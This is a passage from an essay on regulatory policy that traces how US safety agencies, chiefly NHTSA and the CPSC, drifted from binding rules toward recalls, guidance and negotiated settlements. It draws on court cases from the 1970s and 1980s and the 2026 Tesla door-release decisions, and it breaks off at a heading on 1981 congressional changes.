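# Why safety agencies drift toward the least contested enforcement tool, and what that predicts for AI regulators

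## The tools of a safety agency and who can challenge them

A safety agency is a government body that a legislature sets up to reduce deaths and injuries caused by products. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees cars, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods such as cribs and lawn mowers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medicines and medical devices. Congress gave each agency several ways to act. In 1966 it made binding safety requirements for new cars NHTSA's first priority, but the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst recount in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that by the mid-1980s the agency was mostly recalling cars already sold. Other agencies seem to have made similar shifts, though scholars disagree about how large these were and who caused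 them. The disagreement matters for the new bodies that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) because they have many of the same tools.

NHTSA can decline to use one tool on a safety problem and agree to use another, as two decisions about car doors show. The Tesla Model 3 opens from the inside with an electronic button and has a separate mechanical lever for when the car loses power. In November 2025, the owner of a 2022 Model 3 asked NHTSA to open a defect investigation, which can end in a recall. The button had failed after a head-on collision and a fire, and the owner couldn't find the lever and climbed out through a rear window. That same month, another petitioner asked for a rule requiring an obvious mechanical release in every car. On July 24, 2026, NHTSA turned down the investigation and agreed to start work on the rule, as Kovac (2026) reported in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing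 a rethink of car safety rules*.

Within months, a recall would have reached the cars already on the road, which Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* (2026) puts at 179,031. The rule would cover every maker, but only cars not yet built. The petitioner wanted it in force by 2030, but a lawyer for Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety told Kovac that was unlikely because some vehicle rules have taken up to 15 years. NHTSA did have reasons for its decision. It had found one complaint on the point, from the petitioner's own car, and its existing door standard doesn't specify where a manual release must be or how makers must label it. NHTSA (2026) concluded that the problem was "best addressed through the rulemaking process".

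China used both tools. Its rule, which Michigan Public (2026) described in February, requires that doors open mechanically from both inside and outside. New models must comply from January 2027, and models that already hold approval get more time, according to IAA Mobility's *China to Ban Electronic Door Latches and Pop-out Door Handles by 2027* (2026). In August, Chinese regulators also announced a recall of about 2.98 million Teslas, according to KIRO 7's *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles in China over door handle safety risks* (2026). Tesla would update the software so that windows drop after a crash, and add labels showing where the emergency releases are, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The recall did not replace any doors, so it did less for each car than the rule will, but it covered cars already sold, which the rule does not.

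### What each tool does

| Tool | When it acts | Whom it binds | Who must prove what | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule:** a binding requirement for a whole class of firms | Before harm | Every firm in the class | Agency: that the rule meets the statute's tests | Courts, White House, legislature |
| **Premarket approval:** the agency's review before sale | Before harm | Any firm that wants to sell | Firm: that its product passes | Legislature; a firm can sue over a refusal |
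| **Recall:** repair, replacement, refund or withdrawal of a product already sold | After sale, often after injuries | One maker | Agency: a safety defect or a broken rule (if the maker fights) | The maker, through a hearing or a court |
| **Guidance:** a published statement of what the agency expects | Usually before harm | No firm | Nobody | The agency's own leaders or the White House; rarely a court |
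| **Warning letter:** notice to a firm that the agency thinks it has broken the law | After a suspected breach | No firm | Nobody, until a case follows | Rarely anyone |
| **Public warning:** notice of a hazard to buyers | After a hazard appears | No firm | Agency: that its information is fair and accurate | The maker, sometimes, by asking a court to block it |
| **Voluntary standard:** a technical standard from an industry or standards body | Before harm | Firms that choose to adopt it | Nobody | The firms on the drafting committee |
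| **Consent order:** a settlement with binding duties and no decided case | After a suspected breach | The firm that signs | Nobody | The firm, by refusing to sign |
| **Fine:** a penalty for breaking the law | After a breach | The offending firm | Agency: the breach, and often that the firm knew | Courts |

Premarket approval is unusual because delay hurts the company seeking approval. While the FDA studies a new drug, the company loses sales, so it has a strong reason to supply the evidence. Firms have less reason to help an agency finish a rule, because they can keep selling their current products while the agency studies it.

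To write a rule, an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, answers them and issues a final text, a procedure lawyers call notice and comment. Years of study and consultation usually come before the proposal, according to Open Casebook's free teaching text *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, and a lawsuit often follows the final version. By statute, a car safety standard must also be practicable, state its requirements in objective terms and meet the need for safety.

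NHTSA begins a car defect investigation with a preliminary inquiry and may move to a deeper one, called an engineering analysis. If it then finds a defect and the maker will not act, a panel considers whether to force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. Before issuing an order, the agency must let the maker argue that there is no defect, under the U.S. Code. A maker that still refuses can go to court, and the U.S. Code allows the free repair to wait until the case is decided. Even if the maker loses, *49 USC 30120* lets it choose between a repair, a replacement and a refund.

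NHTSA has to prove surprisingly little in such a case. Courts in the 1970s accepted that more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part amounts to a defect, even if nobody has been hurt and nobody knows the cause. Mashaw and Harfst call that burden "as light as the proverbial feather". But in 1988 a federal appeals court refused NHTSA a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early, because the agency had shown no broken part and the cars performed no worse than rivals' cars. A weakness common to the whole industry called for a rule instead. Hidden door releases look much like that kind of weakness, since many carmakers have copied Tesla's handles, so NHTSA's July decision has a better legal footing than its critics allow.

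Forcing a recall is harder for the CPSC. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), a forced recall requires a hearing before an independent officer, a finding that the product is a substantial hazard and that the public needs to know of it, and an order, which may then be challenged in federal court. The Commission therefore negotiates in most cases.

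A safety agency's least contested tools are not necessarily its weakest. The CPSC cannot enforce a voluntary standard, but a firm's failure to meet one can count when the Commission decides whether to act against it. Similarly, NHTSA has said that its own guidance is not binding but that it might enforce it anyway through recalls. Consent orders can reach further than any rule. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler accepted one with thirty obligations and an independent monitor to oversee how the company handled recalls, which gave NHTSA insight into management that, in Mashaw and Harfst's judgment, its standards had never provided.

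Agencies that deal with AI differ in which of these tools they have. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can investigate, sue and settle, as Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) describe in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes much of the US government's technical advice on AI, has no power to investigate, make rules or punish. It works through standards and guidelines that firms may ignore.

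### How a rule gets tested

Firms can challenge a rule before they are punished for breaking it. Under the U.S. Code, anyone adversely affected by a new car safety standard can take it to a federal appeals court within 59 days. This pre-enforcement review spares a firm the choice between obeying a bad rule and breaking it to get a hearing, but judges then examine the rule before anyone has built a product to meet it. Mashaw and Harfst found that this hurt NHTSA badly in its first decade, when courts wanted real-world proof that a technology was feasible and the agency was requiring the technology precisely because few cars had it.

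Courts apply two standards. The general one, "arbitrary and capricious," comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under it, a judge checks whether the agency considered the important parts of the problem, looked at the obvious alternatives and gave reasons that fit the evidence. The rule doesn't have to be the best one available. The other standard, "substantial evidence," applies to each factual finding the agency had to make. The judge checks whether the record has enough support for a reasonable person to accept the finding, taking the contrary evidence into account. This is a lower bar than proving the finding more likely than not.

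Suppose NHTSA required a mechanical lever beside every door handle. Under the general standard, a court would ask why a clear label on the existing lever would not be enough. Under "substantial evidence," it would look for tests or crash records supporting a finding that people miss labels in a burning car. Judges disagree about whether substantial evidence is the stricter standard, and many treat the two as the same test for factual findings.

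The number of findings a statute requires probably matters more than the wording of the standard. Before the CPSC issues a rule under its ordinary procedure, it must find, among other things, that the rule is reasonably necessary, that no less burdensome requirement would be enough, and that the benefits bear a reasonable relation to the costs. Substantial evidence must support each finding, and a challenger can attack any of them.

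The president can effectively veto a rule through White House review. Before an agency may issue a significant rule, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, examines the rule and its estimated costs and benefits, and can send it back. Presidents created this system by executive order, and its modern form dates from 1981. Recalls of a single model, fines and consent orders do not go through this review. Congress can also step in, as it did in 1974 when it banned a device that kept a car from starting until its occupants buckled up.

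### Why guidance and negotiated recalls seldom reach a court

Courts generally hear challenges only to final decisions that change someone's legal position, and guidance, on its face, does not do that. A firm can argue that a guidance document works as a rule in practice and that the agency skipped notice and comment. Firms sometimes win this argument, but *Adjudication*, from Open Casebook, acknowledges that the line between guidance and rules is hard to draw. Firms also have less reason to sue over a document they may lawfully ignore.

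A negotiated recall leaves no order to challenge, because the firm has agreed to it. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained in 2014 that NHTSA had not ordered a recall in thirty-five years. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the agency had little need to, since it usually settles the scope of a recall through negotiation. Manufacturers have strong reasons to settle early. Fighting a recall brings bad press, congressional hearings and lawsuits from injured customers, and a company that hides a defect risks large fines.

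Owners who think a settlement is too weak have almost no way to challenge it, because the Supreme Court held in 1985 that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. Hardly anyone can sue over a recall that is too small or never happens, although a company can sue over a rule it considers too strict.

### Drift, capture and sensible choice

Drift means a lasting move by an agency away from the tool its statute put first and toward one that is harder to challenge. One decision cannot amount to drift, and in the door case NHTSA is, on paper, moving toward a standard, the tool that firms can most easily challenge. Firms can sue over a finished standard, but NHTSA has so far promised only to gather information. Congress changed consumer product law in 1981 to require the CPSC to defer to adequate voluntary standards, so a Commission that relies on them is following its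 statute.

American courts generally let an agency choose its own tools (Open Casebook). They still influence the choice because they determine how burdensome each tool is to use. Magill (2004), in *Agency Choice of Policymaking Form*, describes this as indirect review.

People often explain the result as capture, meaning that an agency has come to serve the firms it regulates. Capture and drift can both produce a shortage of demanding rules, but a captured agency ought to be lenient with every tool. Yet in 2015 NHTSA fined manufacturers $470 million for failures in reporting defects and carrying out recalls. Mashaw and Harfst see the regulators as "resourceful survivors" who adapted to hostile surroundings. That view fits the recall record better than it fits the rules, because many of the rules only required what car makers were already doing, and a captured agency might have written those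 too.

An agency may also change tools because the new one works better. Case-by-case action suits unforeseen problems, while a rule suits a practice that many firms share. But good reasons for a choice can be hard to separate from convenient ones. When NHTSA chose guidelines over a rule for distracting dashboard screens in 2013, it argued that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed rule, that it needed more research to estimate the benefits, and that tests on human drivers vary too much to give the objective measure a standard requires. All three reasons may be true, but the last is also a reason to expect that a rule would fare badly in court.

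NHTSA makes such forecasts openly. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), which explains how the agency decides on petitions like the Model 3 owner's, lists "the likelihood of success in litigation" alongside the agency's priorities. This is legitimate, since a rule that a court strikes down protects nobody. But it means that expected resistance affects the choice from the start, which raises the question of how far agencies choose tools for their safety value and how far they choose them to avoid resistance. The cases that best help answer this are those in which the resistance changed but the hazard did not, and those in which an agency kept using a tool after evidence had accumulated that it saved few lives.

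## Cars, 1966 to 1986: from safety standards to recalls

Scholars who argue that agencies retreat from rules usually begin with cars. Road deaths had fallen for most of the postwar years, but they rose from 5.2 to 5.5 per 100 million miles driven between 1961 and 1965, according to *Cars and Carnage* (Tedlow and Hundt, 1992). In 1966 Congress responded by unanimously passing the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which created the agency that became NHTSA. About one in six Americans then worked in making, supplying or servicing cars, and the industry had never faced federal safety regulation.

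Congress expected the agency to work mainly by issuing rules. It also expected the agency to require safety performance that firms would not have developed unprompted, an approach called technology forcing. Reformers of the time distrusted older agencies that decided one case at a time, which they found slow and ineffective. Safety was to come before cost, and the Senate committee called safety "the overriding consideration".

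Congress added recalls "almost as an afterthought", as Mashaw and Harfst put it. Neither the original House bill nor the original Senate bill had a clause on defects. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted how one was added in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975). Senator Walter Mondale proposed the clause in April 1966, after committees heard that carmakers either hid defects from buyers or wrote to them about unnamed "improvements". His amendment only required carmakers to tell owners about safety defects, not to pay for repairs. Congress expected little from this power, since broken parts cause very few crashes. A federal survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, traced 2.4 percent of them to the condition of the vehicle.

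The agency issued its first standards early in 1967. Congress had told it to base them on existing safety standards, so many required what carmakers were already doing. Nine life-saving technologies in that first set were on at least half of new cars by the time the standards took effect. The agency still issued standards quickly. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told Congress in 2013 that NHTSA had issued more standards in its first five years than in the next forty. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who disputes that NHTSA ever retreated from rulemaking, counted an average of 49 final rule documents a year from 1967 to 1976 and 19 a year over the following decade. Those documents include amendments, so the count is a better measure of activity than of new requirements. One standard produced 24 notices in a little over three years.

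### The crash-test dummy

That standard was number 208, which at first required only seat belts. Few people wore them. By the early 1970s, 20 to 30 percent of occupants used lap belts and 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder harness. In July 1969 the agency proposed that cars should protect people who did nothing to protect themselves, using devices it called passive restraints. In practice it had airbags in mind.

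After several amendments, the rule had three stages. From January 1972, a carmaker could install full passive protection, padding with lap belts, or better belts with a warning signal. From August 1973, the options were full passive protection, passive protection for the front seats in a head-on crash, or belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. From August 1975, every car would need full passive protection.

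Chrysler, Jeep, American Motors, Ford and a group of importers sued, and the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided their case in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972). The judges first rejected the agency's argument that they should check only whether it had followed the right procedure and considered the comments rationally. They reasoned that only the evidence could show whether a standard was practicable, objective and needed for safety, as the statute required. They also worried that if courts reviewed only procedure, a carmaker facing a fine could attack the substance of the rule in its defense, and the industry might wait years to learn whether the rule was valid.

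The judges next considered whether the agency could force carmakers to develop new technology. The carmakers argued that it could require only devices that were ready to install. The judges disagreed, noting that in 1966 a House committee had rejected the industry trade association's request to tie the pace of the rules to the industry's own pace of innovation. The agency could therefore demand safety performance that firms would reach only by spending more on research, though it could not demand the impossible or drive a firm out of business.

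The judges also found the rule practicable. General Motors had announced plans to put passive protection in all its 1975 cars, and Ford had just delivered the first of 200 airbag cars to an insurance company. The evidence was mixed on whether airbags protected people better than belts. A Swedish study of more than 28,000 crashes had found no deaths below 60 miles an hour among people wearing both lap and shoulder belts, and belts did better in rollovers. But airbags spread the force over more of the body and worked for people who forgot to buckle up. The judges left the choice between airbags and belts to the agency.

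The judges sided with the carmakers on the test dummy. The agency planned to crash each model with a dummy inside and measure the forces on its head and chest. The industry specification it had borrowed for the dummy allowed the neck to be stiff or floppy, let the chest vary widely and only loosely specified the head's construction, so two laboratories could test the same car with correctly built dummies and get opposite results. The judges held that an "objective" test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions. The agency had known about the problem. It described the dummy as the best available, promised a better one, and offered not to penalize a maker if the dummy had caused a bad result. The judges rejected this offer because the agency would still be using its own judgment to decide the cause.

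The court struck down only one paragraph of the standard, but it did far more damage by ordering the agency to delay passive restraints until a reasonable time after it had specified a proper test dummy. NHTSA explained in a letter that the dummy had become its main focus and that it could not set a date for passive restraints until it had dealt with the comments on a new dummy. Judge William Miller, who dissented in part, warned that the ruling would postpone the technology indefinitely. He thought "objective" should mean only "measurable", and that the agency could make the industry improve the dummy while it developed the airbag. The majority thought it unfair to make a firm invent both a device and the instrument for testing it.

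NHTSA won almost every legal point it needed and lost on a flaw that it had admitted and could fix. Mashaw and Harfst still treat the case as a grave defeat, partly because of its timing. NHTSA was about to move from rules about particular parts to rules that set a required result and let firms decide how to achieve it. Such a rule depends entirely on its test, so a strict reading of "objective" does the most harm to rules meant to force firms to develop new technology.

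### Six losses in ten cases

By Mashaw and Harfst's count, NHTSA lost six of the ten rulemaking cases that courts decided between 1968 and 1978. The sample is small, and only two of the losses, the Chrysler case and a 1978 case about truck brakes, concerned rules meant to force a new technology. Of the other four, three were about tires and one was about turn-signal flashers.

The tire cases show what evidence judges expected from NHTSA. A retreaded tire is a worn casing with a new tread fused onto it, and in the early 1970s about one American tire in four was a retread. NHTSA required retreads to pass the same laboratory tests as new tires, including 34 hours on a smooth steel wheel under a growing load. In the industry's own tests, 28 percent of retreads failed for endurance and 17 percent failed at high speed. In *H & H Tire Company v. United States Department of Transportation* (1972),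 the Seventh Circuit set aside the endurance and high-speed tests because NHTSA had not studied what compliance would cost some 8,500 mostly small retreaders and had little evidence that a tire's performance on a steel wheel predicted its safety on a road.

Judge John Paul Stevens, later a Supreme Court justice, went further in a separate opinion. He reasoned that if retreads cost more, some drivers would keep their bald tires longer, so the agency had to identify the rule's costs and find that its benefits outweighed them. As a result, retreads lost their federal performance requirements, which NHTSA later explained in a letter about a buyer whose new treads had come off after 15 miles. The D.C. Circuit (1974) also threw out a labeling rule for retreads because the agency had offered only "mere assertions" that small firms could afford to comply.

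The truck brake standard caused the agency more trouble. In 1970 NHTSA proposed that a heavy truck going 60 miles an hour should stop within 217 feet without locking its wheels for more than a moment. It then relaxed the limit in four steps to 293 feet. To comply, manufacturers fitted stronger front brakes and antilock devices, small computers on each axle that release the brake for an instant when a wheel begins to lock. The rule took effect for trucks in March 1975, and the devices soon failed in large numbers. The trucking company Consolidated Freightways spot-checked its trailers and found 65 percent malfunctioning, and General Motors found that 59 percent of its customers' devices were not working. Radio interference could disable the brakes without warning. Some drivers disconnected the warning lights, and the bus company Greyhound disconnected the devices as soon as its new buses arrived.

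When an antilock device failed, the stronger front brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife. Yet in July 1976 NHTSA's lawyers admitted in court that the agency had done no compliance testing since its truck brake rule took effect. In *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit accepted that trucks needed better brakes but struck down the rule's stopping distance. It also barred NHTSA from enforcing an antilock requirement until the agency had convincing data from vehicles already using antilock.

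As Mashaw and Harfst argue, early lawsuits make it hard to defend a rule requiring new technology, because nobody has road experience with it yet. That fits the truck case less well. By 1978 trucks with antilock brakes had been on the road for three years, with bad results that judges could hardly have ignored. The problem is the court's remedy, because an agency that must show reliable use before enforcing a rule has to wait for firms to adopt the technology on their own.

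In the 1960s and 1970s Congress gave several new health and safety agencies power to make law for large parts of the economy. Judges believed that unelected lawmakers needed a check, so they developed what lawyers came to call hard look review, in which a court examines an agency's evidence and reasoning closely. The carmakers took full advantage of it. Ditlow told Congress that an industry executive had once said the companies fought even minor proposals to keep the agency from getting to the major ones. The remark is secondhand, but it matches how the companies behaved.

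### Wheels and pitman arms

The same carmakers also fought recalls in court, with much less success. The dispute behind the *Wheels* case began in September 1968, when Ralph Nader wrote to the agency about an accident caused by a broken wheel. General Motors had put the wheels on about 200,000 pickup trucks from the 1960 to 1965 model years. The company blamed owners for overloading the trucks and offered in 1969 to replace the wheels on those carrying campers or other special bodies, about 50,000 in all. The agency accepted, and Nader sued to reopen the matter. In November 1970 the agency ordered General Motors to notify the remaining owners, but the company refused.

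The government took affidavits from 160 truck owners, who reported 436 wheel failures. The trial judge held that a large number of failures proves a defect, whatever the cause. General Motors argued that a wheel is not defective if it breaks only when an owner ignores the weight limit. In 1975 the D.C. Circuit rejected both positions. It held that the government need only show a significant number of failures that ordinary aging does not explain, without showing why they happened. The manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that owners abused the part in ways nobody could have foreseen. Some overloading was foreseeable, and a lawyer for General Motors had conceded that "everybody knows that trucks are overloaded on occasion". But some of the government's own affidavits described trucks loaded far beyond their limits, so the judges sent the case back for trial.

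Two years later the agency won outright in a case about the pitman arm, a steering part, in 1959 and 1960 Cadillacs. When the arm breaks, the driver cannot steer. General Motors had sold six times as many replacement arms for those models as for the models of neighboring years. It argued that the arms broke only in parking and tight, slow turns, and that nobody had reported a death or injury. Its expert calculated a less than one percent chance that the defect would kill anyone in the remaining life of the roughly 40,000 cars still in use. The trial judge sided with the company, but the D.C. Circuit reversed him in a few paragraphs in *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977). It held that frequent failures of a part that controls the steering were enough to show an unreasonable risk. Judge Harold Leventhal, who had written the *Wheels* opinion, wanted a new trial, although he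 too thought the company's accident data far too thin.

NHTSA also won recall cases over carburetors, seat backs and windshield wipers. It won the Cadillac case even though the cars were about 17 years old and the forecast was two injuries. In 1978 its chief counsel, Frank Berndt, wrote in a memo that the failure of a critical part was enough for a recall, with or without accident data. In the retread case, by contrast, NHTSA had to show that its tests predicted safety on the road and that the gain was worth the cost.

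Industry pressure alone does not easily explain NHTSA's shift toward recalls, because carmakers resisted both recalls and standards. General Motors spent years in court over recall cases involving wheels and pitman arms, much as the carmakers did over the passive restraint standard. The judges' rulings made recalls far easier to defend than standards.

### The interlock

Congress was moving in the same direction. The Chrysler ruling had blocked airbags but left the ignition interlock in place, so carmakers fitted interlocks to their 1974 models. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed the device, but NHTSA had not wanted it and had ruled in 1971 that such systems did not count as passive protection. The agency added the interlock to the rule only after President Nixon met Ford officials and political pressure followed.

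Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock and flooded Congress with complaints. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save ten thousand lives a year, but in 1974 Congress banned them, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Congress also gave itself the power to veto safety rules, which the courts later found unconstitutional. NHTSA took the blame for the interlock, though a carmaker had promoted it and the White House had pushed for it.

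In the same statute, Congress made recalls much stronger. Manufacturers now had to repair safety defects at no cost to the owner and report more to the agency. The largest fine for a series of violations doubled, from $400,000 to $800,000, and NHTSA gained the power to demand documents and inspect factories. The agency could also order a manufacturer to send owners a provisional warning while the two sides were still in court. Recalls were easier to support politically than the interlock, which drivers had to deal with every time they started the car, because a recall gave owners a free repair at the manufacturer's expense.

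### Economists, lawyers and engineers

From the mid-1970s White House staff also reviewed the costs and benefits of proposed safety standards with growing rigor, first through a special review group and later through OMB. Recalls faced no such review, even inside the agency. At NHTSA's public hearing on truck brakes in October 1975, the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a White House body, testified that the rule might cost $400 million a year in capital costs alone. The industry made similar arguments about cars. One critic told President Carter that federal regulation could add more than $800 to the average price of a car by the early 1980s, according to the Cato Institute's *Crying Wolf* (1978). NHTSA tried to answer with dollar figures of its own, publishing studies in 1975 and 1977 of what crashes cost society in lost income, medical care and legal expenses.

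These pressures changed who ran the agency. Mashaw and Harfst describe safety engineers gradually losing control to lawyers and cost-benefit analysts. The head of the rulemaking office, who strongly favored technology forcing, ended up at a research facility in East Liberty, Ohio, and a policy planner trained in cost-benefit analysis replaced him. By 1978 new internal procedures had formally put lawyers and analysts in charge of rulemaking, with repeated rounds of review meant to protect the agency from courts, Congress and the White House. These procedures probably made each rule easier to defend but slower to finish. They also meant that more favorable court rulings later would not by themselves have returned control to the engineers.

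### How far recalls grew

Carmakers recalled about 15 million vehicles from 1966 to 1970 and more than 39 million from 1976 to 1980, according to Mashaw and Harfst. But NHTSA reported in 2004 that no major new standard took effect between 1974 and 1986, so the cost and weight of safety equipment in cars changed little.

Recall totals overstate how many cars were repaired. Tedlow and Hundt cite figures showing that about 75 percent of owners responded to recalls between 1966 and 1974 when the manufacturer paid, and that the average response fell to 50 percent by 1980. If those rates held across all recalls, the number of vehicles repaired rose from about 11 million to about 20 million, a much smaller increase than the recall totals suggest. Recalls could still be expensive for manufacturers. Firestone's recall of its radial tires cost the company $135 million, more than its entire net income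 for 1977, so an agency trying to avoid conflict with industry would not have chosen recalls.

The effect of fewer rules on drivers is harder to establish. Tedlow and Hundt quote an economic study that found that most of the improvement in car safety came in the 1966 to 1974 model years, when NHTSA was writing most of its standards. If that is right, the agency moved away from the tool that was working. But many of those early standards spread the use of equipment that carmakers had already begun to install, so part of the improvement would have happened without the standards.

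### State Farm

In 1977 Transportation Secretary Brock Adams issued a new passive-restraint requirement, which would begin with large cars in the 1982 model year and reach small cars by 1984. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative law firm, sued, arguing that nobody had proved the devices effective. Nader sued too, because he thought the law did not allow a gradual phase-in. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), and Congress did not veto it. Mashaw and Harfst's count of ten cases ends a year before this decision, so it leaves out NHTSA's most important victory.

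Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 after promising relief for the car industry, and that October NHTSA withdrew the rule. It reasoned that the rule might save few lives, because carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic seat belts, most of which people could detach. Insurance companies sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must justify withdrawing a rule just as it must justify issuing one. All nine justices found that NHTSA had failed to do so, because it had never considered requiring airbags instead. Five also rejected its reasoning about belts. The other four would have accepted that reasoning, and thought a new president was entitled to have agencies reconsider old rules.

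Judges demanded evidence and reasons in 1983 much as they had in 1972, but this time the demand protected a rule, which suggests that courts were not simply hostile to safety rules. Other agencies also had trouble repealing rules. DeLong, in *Repealing Rules* (1983), observed that the Reagan administration had promised less regulation but struggled to undo much of it. Strict review seems to favor whatever policy is already in force. In 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole ordered carmakers to phase in passive restraints unless states with two-thirds of the population passed seat-belt laws. NHTSA later found that the largest gains in lives saved came with such laws.

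The *State Farm* ruling protects finished rules but did not make new ones easier to write. An agency that never starts a rule seldom has to explain itself to a judge, so a cautious official could conclude from the ruling that rules are hard to issue and hard to withdraw, and that it is safest not to write them. That reading fits NHTSA's record, but the record contains no evidence that officials reasoned this way.

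### Legal culture

In *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, Mashaw and Harfst (1990) attributed NHTSA's shift to recalls to the legal environment around the agency, rather than to a better idea of the public interest or pressure from the car industry or any other interest group. They call this the legal culture hypothesis. By legal culture they mean the shared view of which government actions are legitimate that emerges from courts, Congress and the president together. In their account, Americans distrust officials who impose requirements on everyone in advance, but readily accept action against a firm whose product has already failed. In 2017 they wrote that Congress had grafted a regulatory revolution onto this culture, and "over time, legal culture rejected the graft". Technology-forcing rules had no familiar legal model, while recalls resembled ordinary lawsuits over faulty products, which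 courts were then making easier for consumers to win.

Tedlow and Hundt found Mashaw and Harfst's account too lawyerly. They thought it gave too little weight to foreign competition, with imports taking nearly 29 percent of the American car market by 1980, and they doubted that legal culture would affect every kind of product in the same way. They have a point about the early 1980s, when the industry's struggles gave Reagan a reason, largely unrelated to judges, to relax rules. But foreign competition does not explain why Congress strengthened recalls in the same law that banned the interlock, or why judges required so much less proof in the Cadillac case than in the retread case. Mashaw and Harfst's account explains both. In their view, the country had given NHTSA a task that the agency felt compelled to abandon, and "no rhetorical tools with which to justify its withdrawal".

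## Consumer products, 1972 to 2026: voluntary standards and negotiated recalls

The CPSC also came to rely on recalls, but Congress pushed it toward them more directly than it pushed NHTSA. In 1970 a study commission created by Congress recommended an independent agency with broad power to write safety standards for household goods. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 established that agency, which opened the following May. It oversees about 15,000 categories of product, according to *Statement of Robert S. Adler* (Adler, 2012), testimony to a House committee by a commissioner who had known the agency since its first year.

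The 1972 Act let the Commission set standards, and ban a product if no standard could make it safe enough. After a hearing, it could order a firm to repair, replace or refund a dangerous product. It could also ask a federal court to seize goods that posed an imminent danger. Anyone could petition for a standard and sue if the Commission refused. Before drafting a standard, the Commission invited outsiders to offer to draft it, so industry often helped write the text from the beginning. Five commissioners run the agency, with no more than three from one party, and the Act lets the president remove them only for neglect of duty or malfeasance.

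### Pool slides, lawn mowers and foam

The first standard covered swimming pool slides. Aqua Slide 'N' Dive had made 95 percent of the 350,000 in use in the United States. In 1973 federal officials were threatening to ban the slides or force the company to buy them back, so the company asked for a standard instead. The Commission gave the drafting to the National Swimming Pool Institute, a trade association, whose committee included Aqua Slide's president, an orthopedic surgeon and the sports editor of a newspaper. Aqua Slide later sued over the standard.

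Adults using a slide for the first time risked paralysis because they sometimes went down headfirst and struck the bottom of the pool. The standard required signs that warned of paralysis, and instructions to put large slides in deep water. It also required a chain across the ladder, because deep water raised the risk that children would drown.

The Fifth Circuit (1978), a federal appeals court, struck down the signs, the chain and the instructions. The Commission had found no more than 11 cases of paralysis in six years, a risk of about one in 10 million, which is lower than an average person's risk of dying by lightning. The judges thought the injury was so terrible that they would uphold almost any standard likely to reduce it, but they saw little proof that this one would do so. The Commission had never tested its signs. One committee member had spent two days trying an earlier version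 and reported that few readers did more than glance at it. A consultant had tried the chain on his neighbors' children in his backyard. The only study of how the standard would affect slide sales arrived after the public comment period closed, so critics had no real chance to answer it.

Judge John Minor Wisdom agreed that the cost evidence was too weak, but he thought the agency needed hardly any data to show that some people read warning signs, and he was probably right. The majority also found it odd that the Commission had not simply run a public education campaign, which could have reached owners of existing slides as well as buyers of new ones. That was sensible advice about pool slides, but it also pointed the agency toward a tool that imposes no legal obligations.

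The Fifth Circuit's *Southland Mower Company v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1980) concerned a much more common injury, cuts from walk-behind power mowers. The mowers cut about 77,000 people a year, and about 9,900 of them lost at least part of a finger or toe. The Commission's standard required the blade to stop within three seconds after the user let go of the handle. The manufacturers said this was too short, and a consumer advocate, John Hayward, said it was too long.

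This time the Commission had evidence from four studies that timed how quickly people could reach the blade. The government had also tested 50 mowers with the necessary clutch for four months without a failure, and two manufacturers already sold mowers that complied. The Commission estimated that the safety features would cost a buyer $4.40 a year over the mower's life and save $5.30 in injury costs, not counting pain and suffering. The judges accepted all of this. The agency had again finished its economic report after comments closed, but it had already published much of the underlying data.

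The judges rejected only the requirement to test the grass chute with a foot-shaped probe. Just one of the 36 foot injuries in the Commission's sample had happened at the chute, and the judges would not draw a statistical conclusion from a single accident. The industry's voluntary standard already included such a test, but that did not change their decision. Under this reading, what most firms had agreed to do could help show that a requirement was reasonable, but the Commission still had to prove that it was needed.

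The agency fared much worse in the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). In April 1982, after six years of work, the Commission had banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that installers pumped into the walls of houses and that gives off formaldehyde gas. The Commission estimated that living for nine years in a home insulated with the foam would add up to 51 cases of cancer per million residents.

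The estimate rested on two sets of data, and the judges found both inadequate. The first was gas measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, but residents of 827 had already complained about the foam, so the sample was not typical. The second was a laboratory study in which 240 rats breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million of formaldehyde and 103 of them developed nasal cancer. Insulated homes averaged 0.08 parts per million. The judges noted that the prediction would have changed drastically if 20 more or 20 fewer rats had developed cancer.

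The Commission had also relied on reports of coughs, headaches and sore eyes. The judges agreed that these complaints pointed to a real problem, but the agency had not estimated how likely the symptoms were at the gas levels found in homes. Its cancer case also failed, because it had put thin data into a precise model, so the judges vacated the whole ban. They conceded that the foam appeared to raise formaldehyde levels, and that the industry's studies of about 10,000 workers were too small to detect a risk of that size, but under the Act that uncertainty counted against the agency.

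### What Congress changed in 1981

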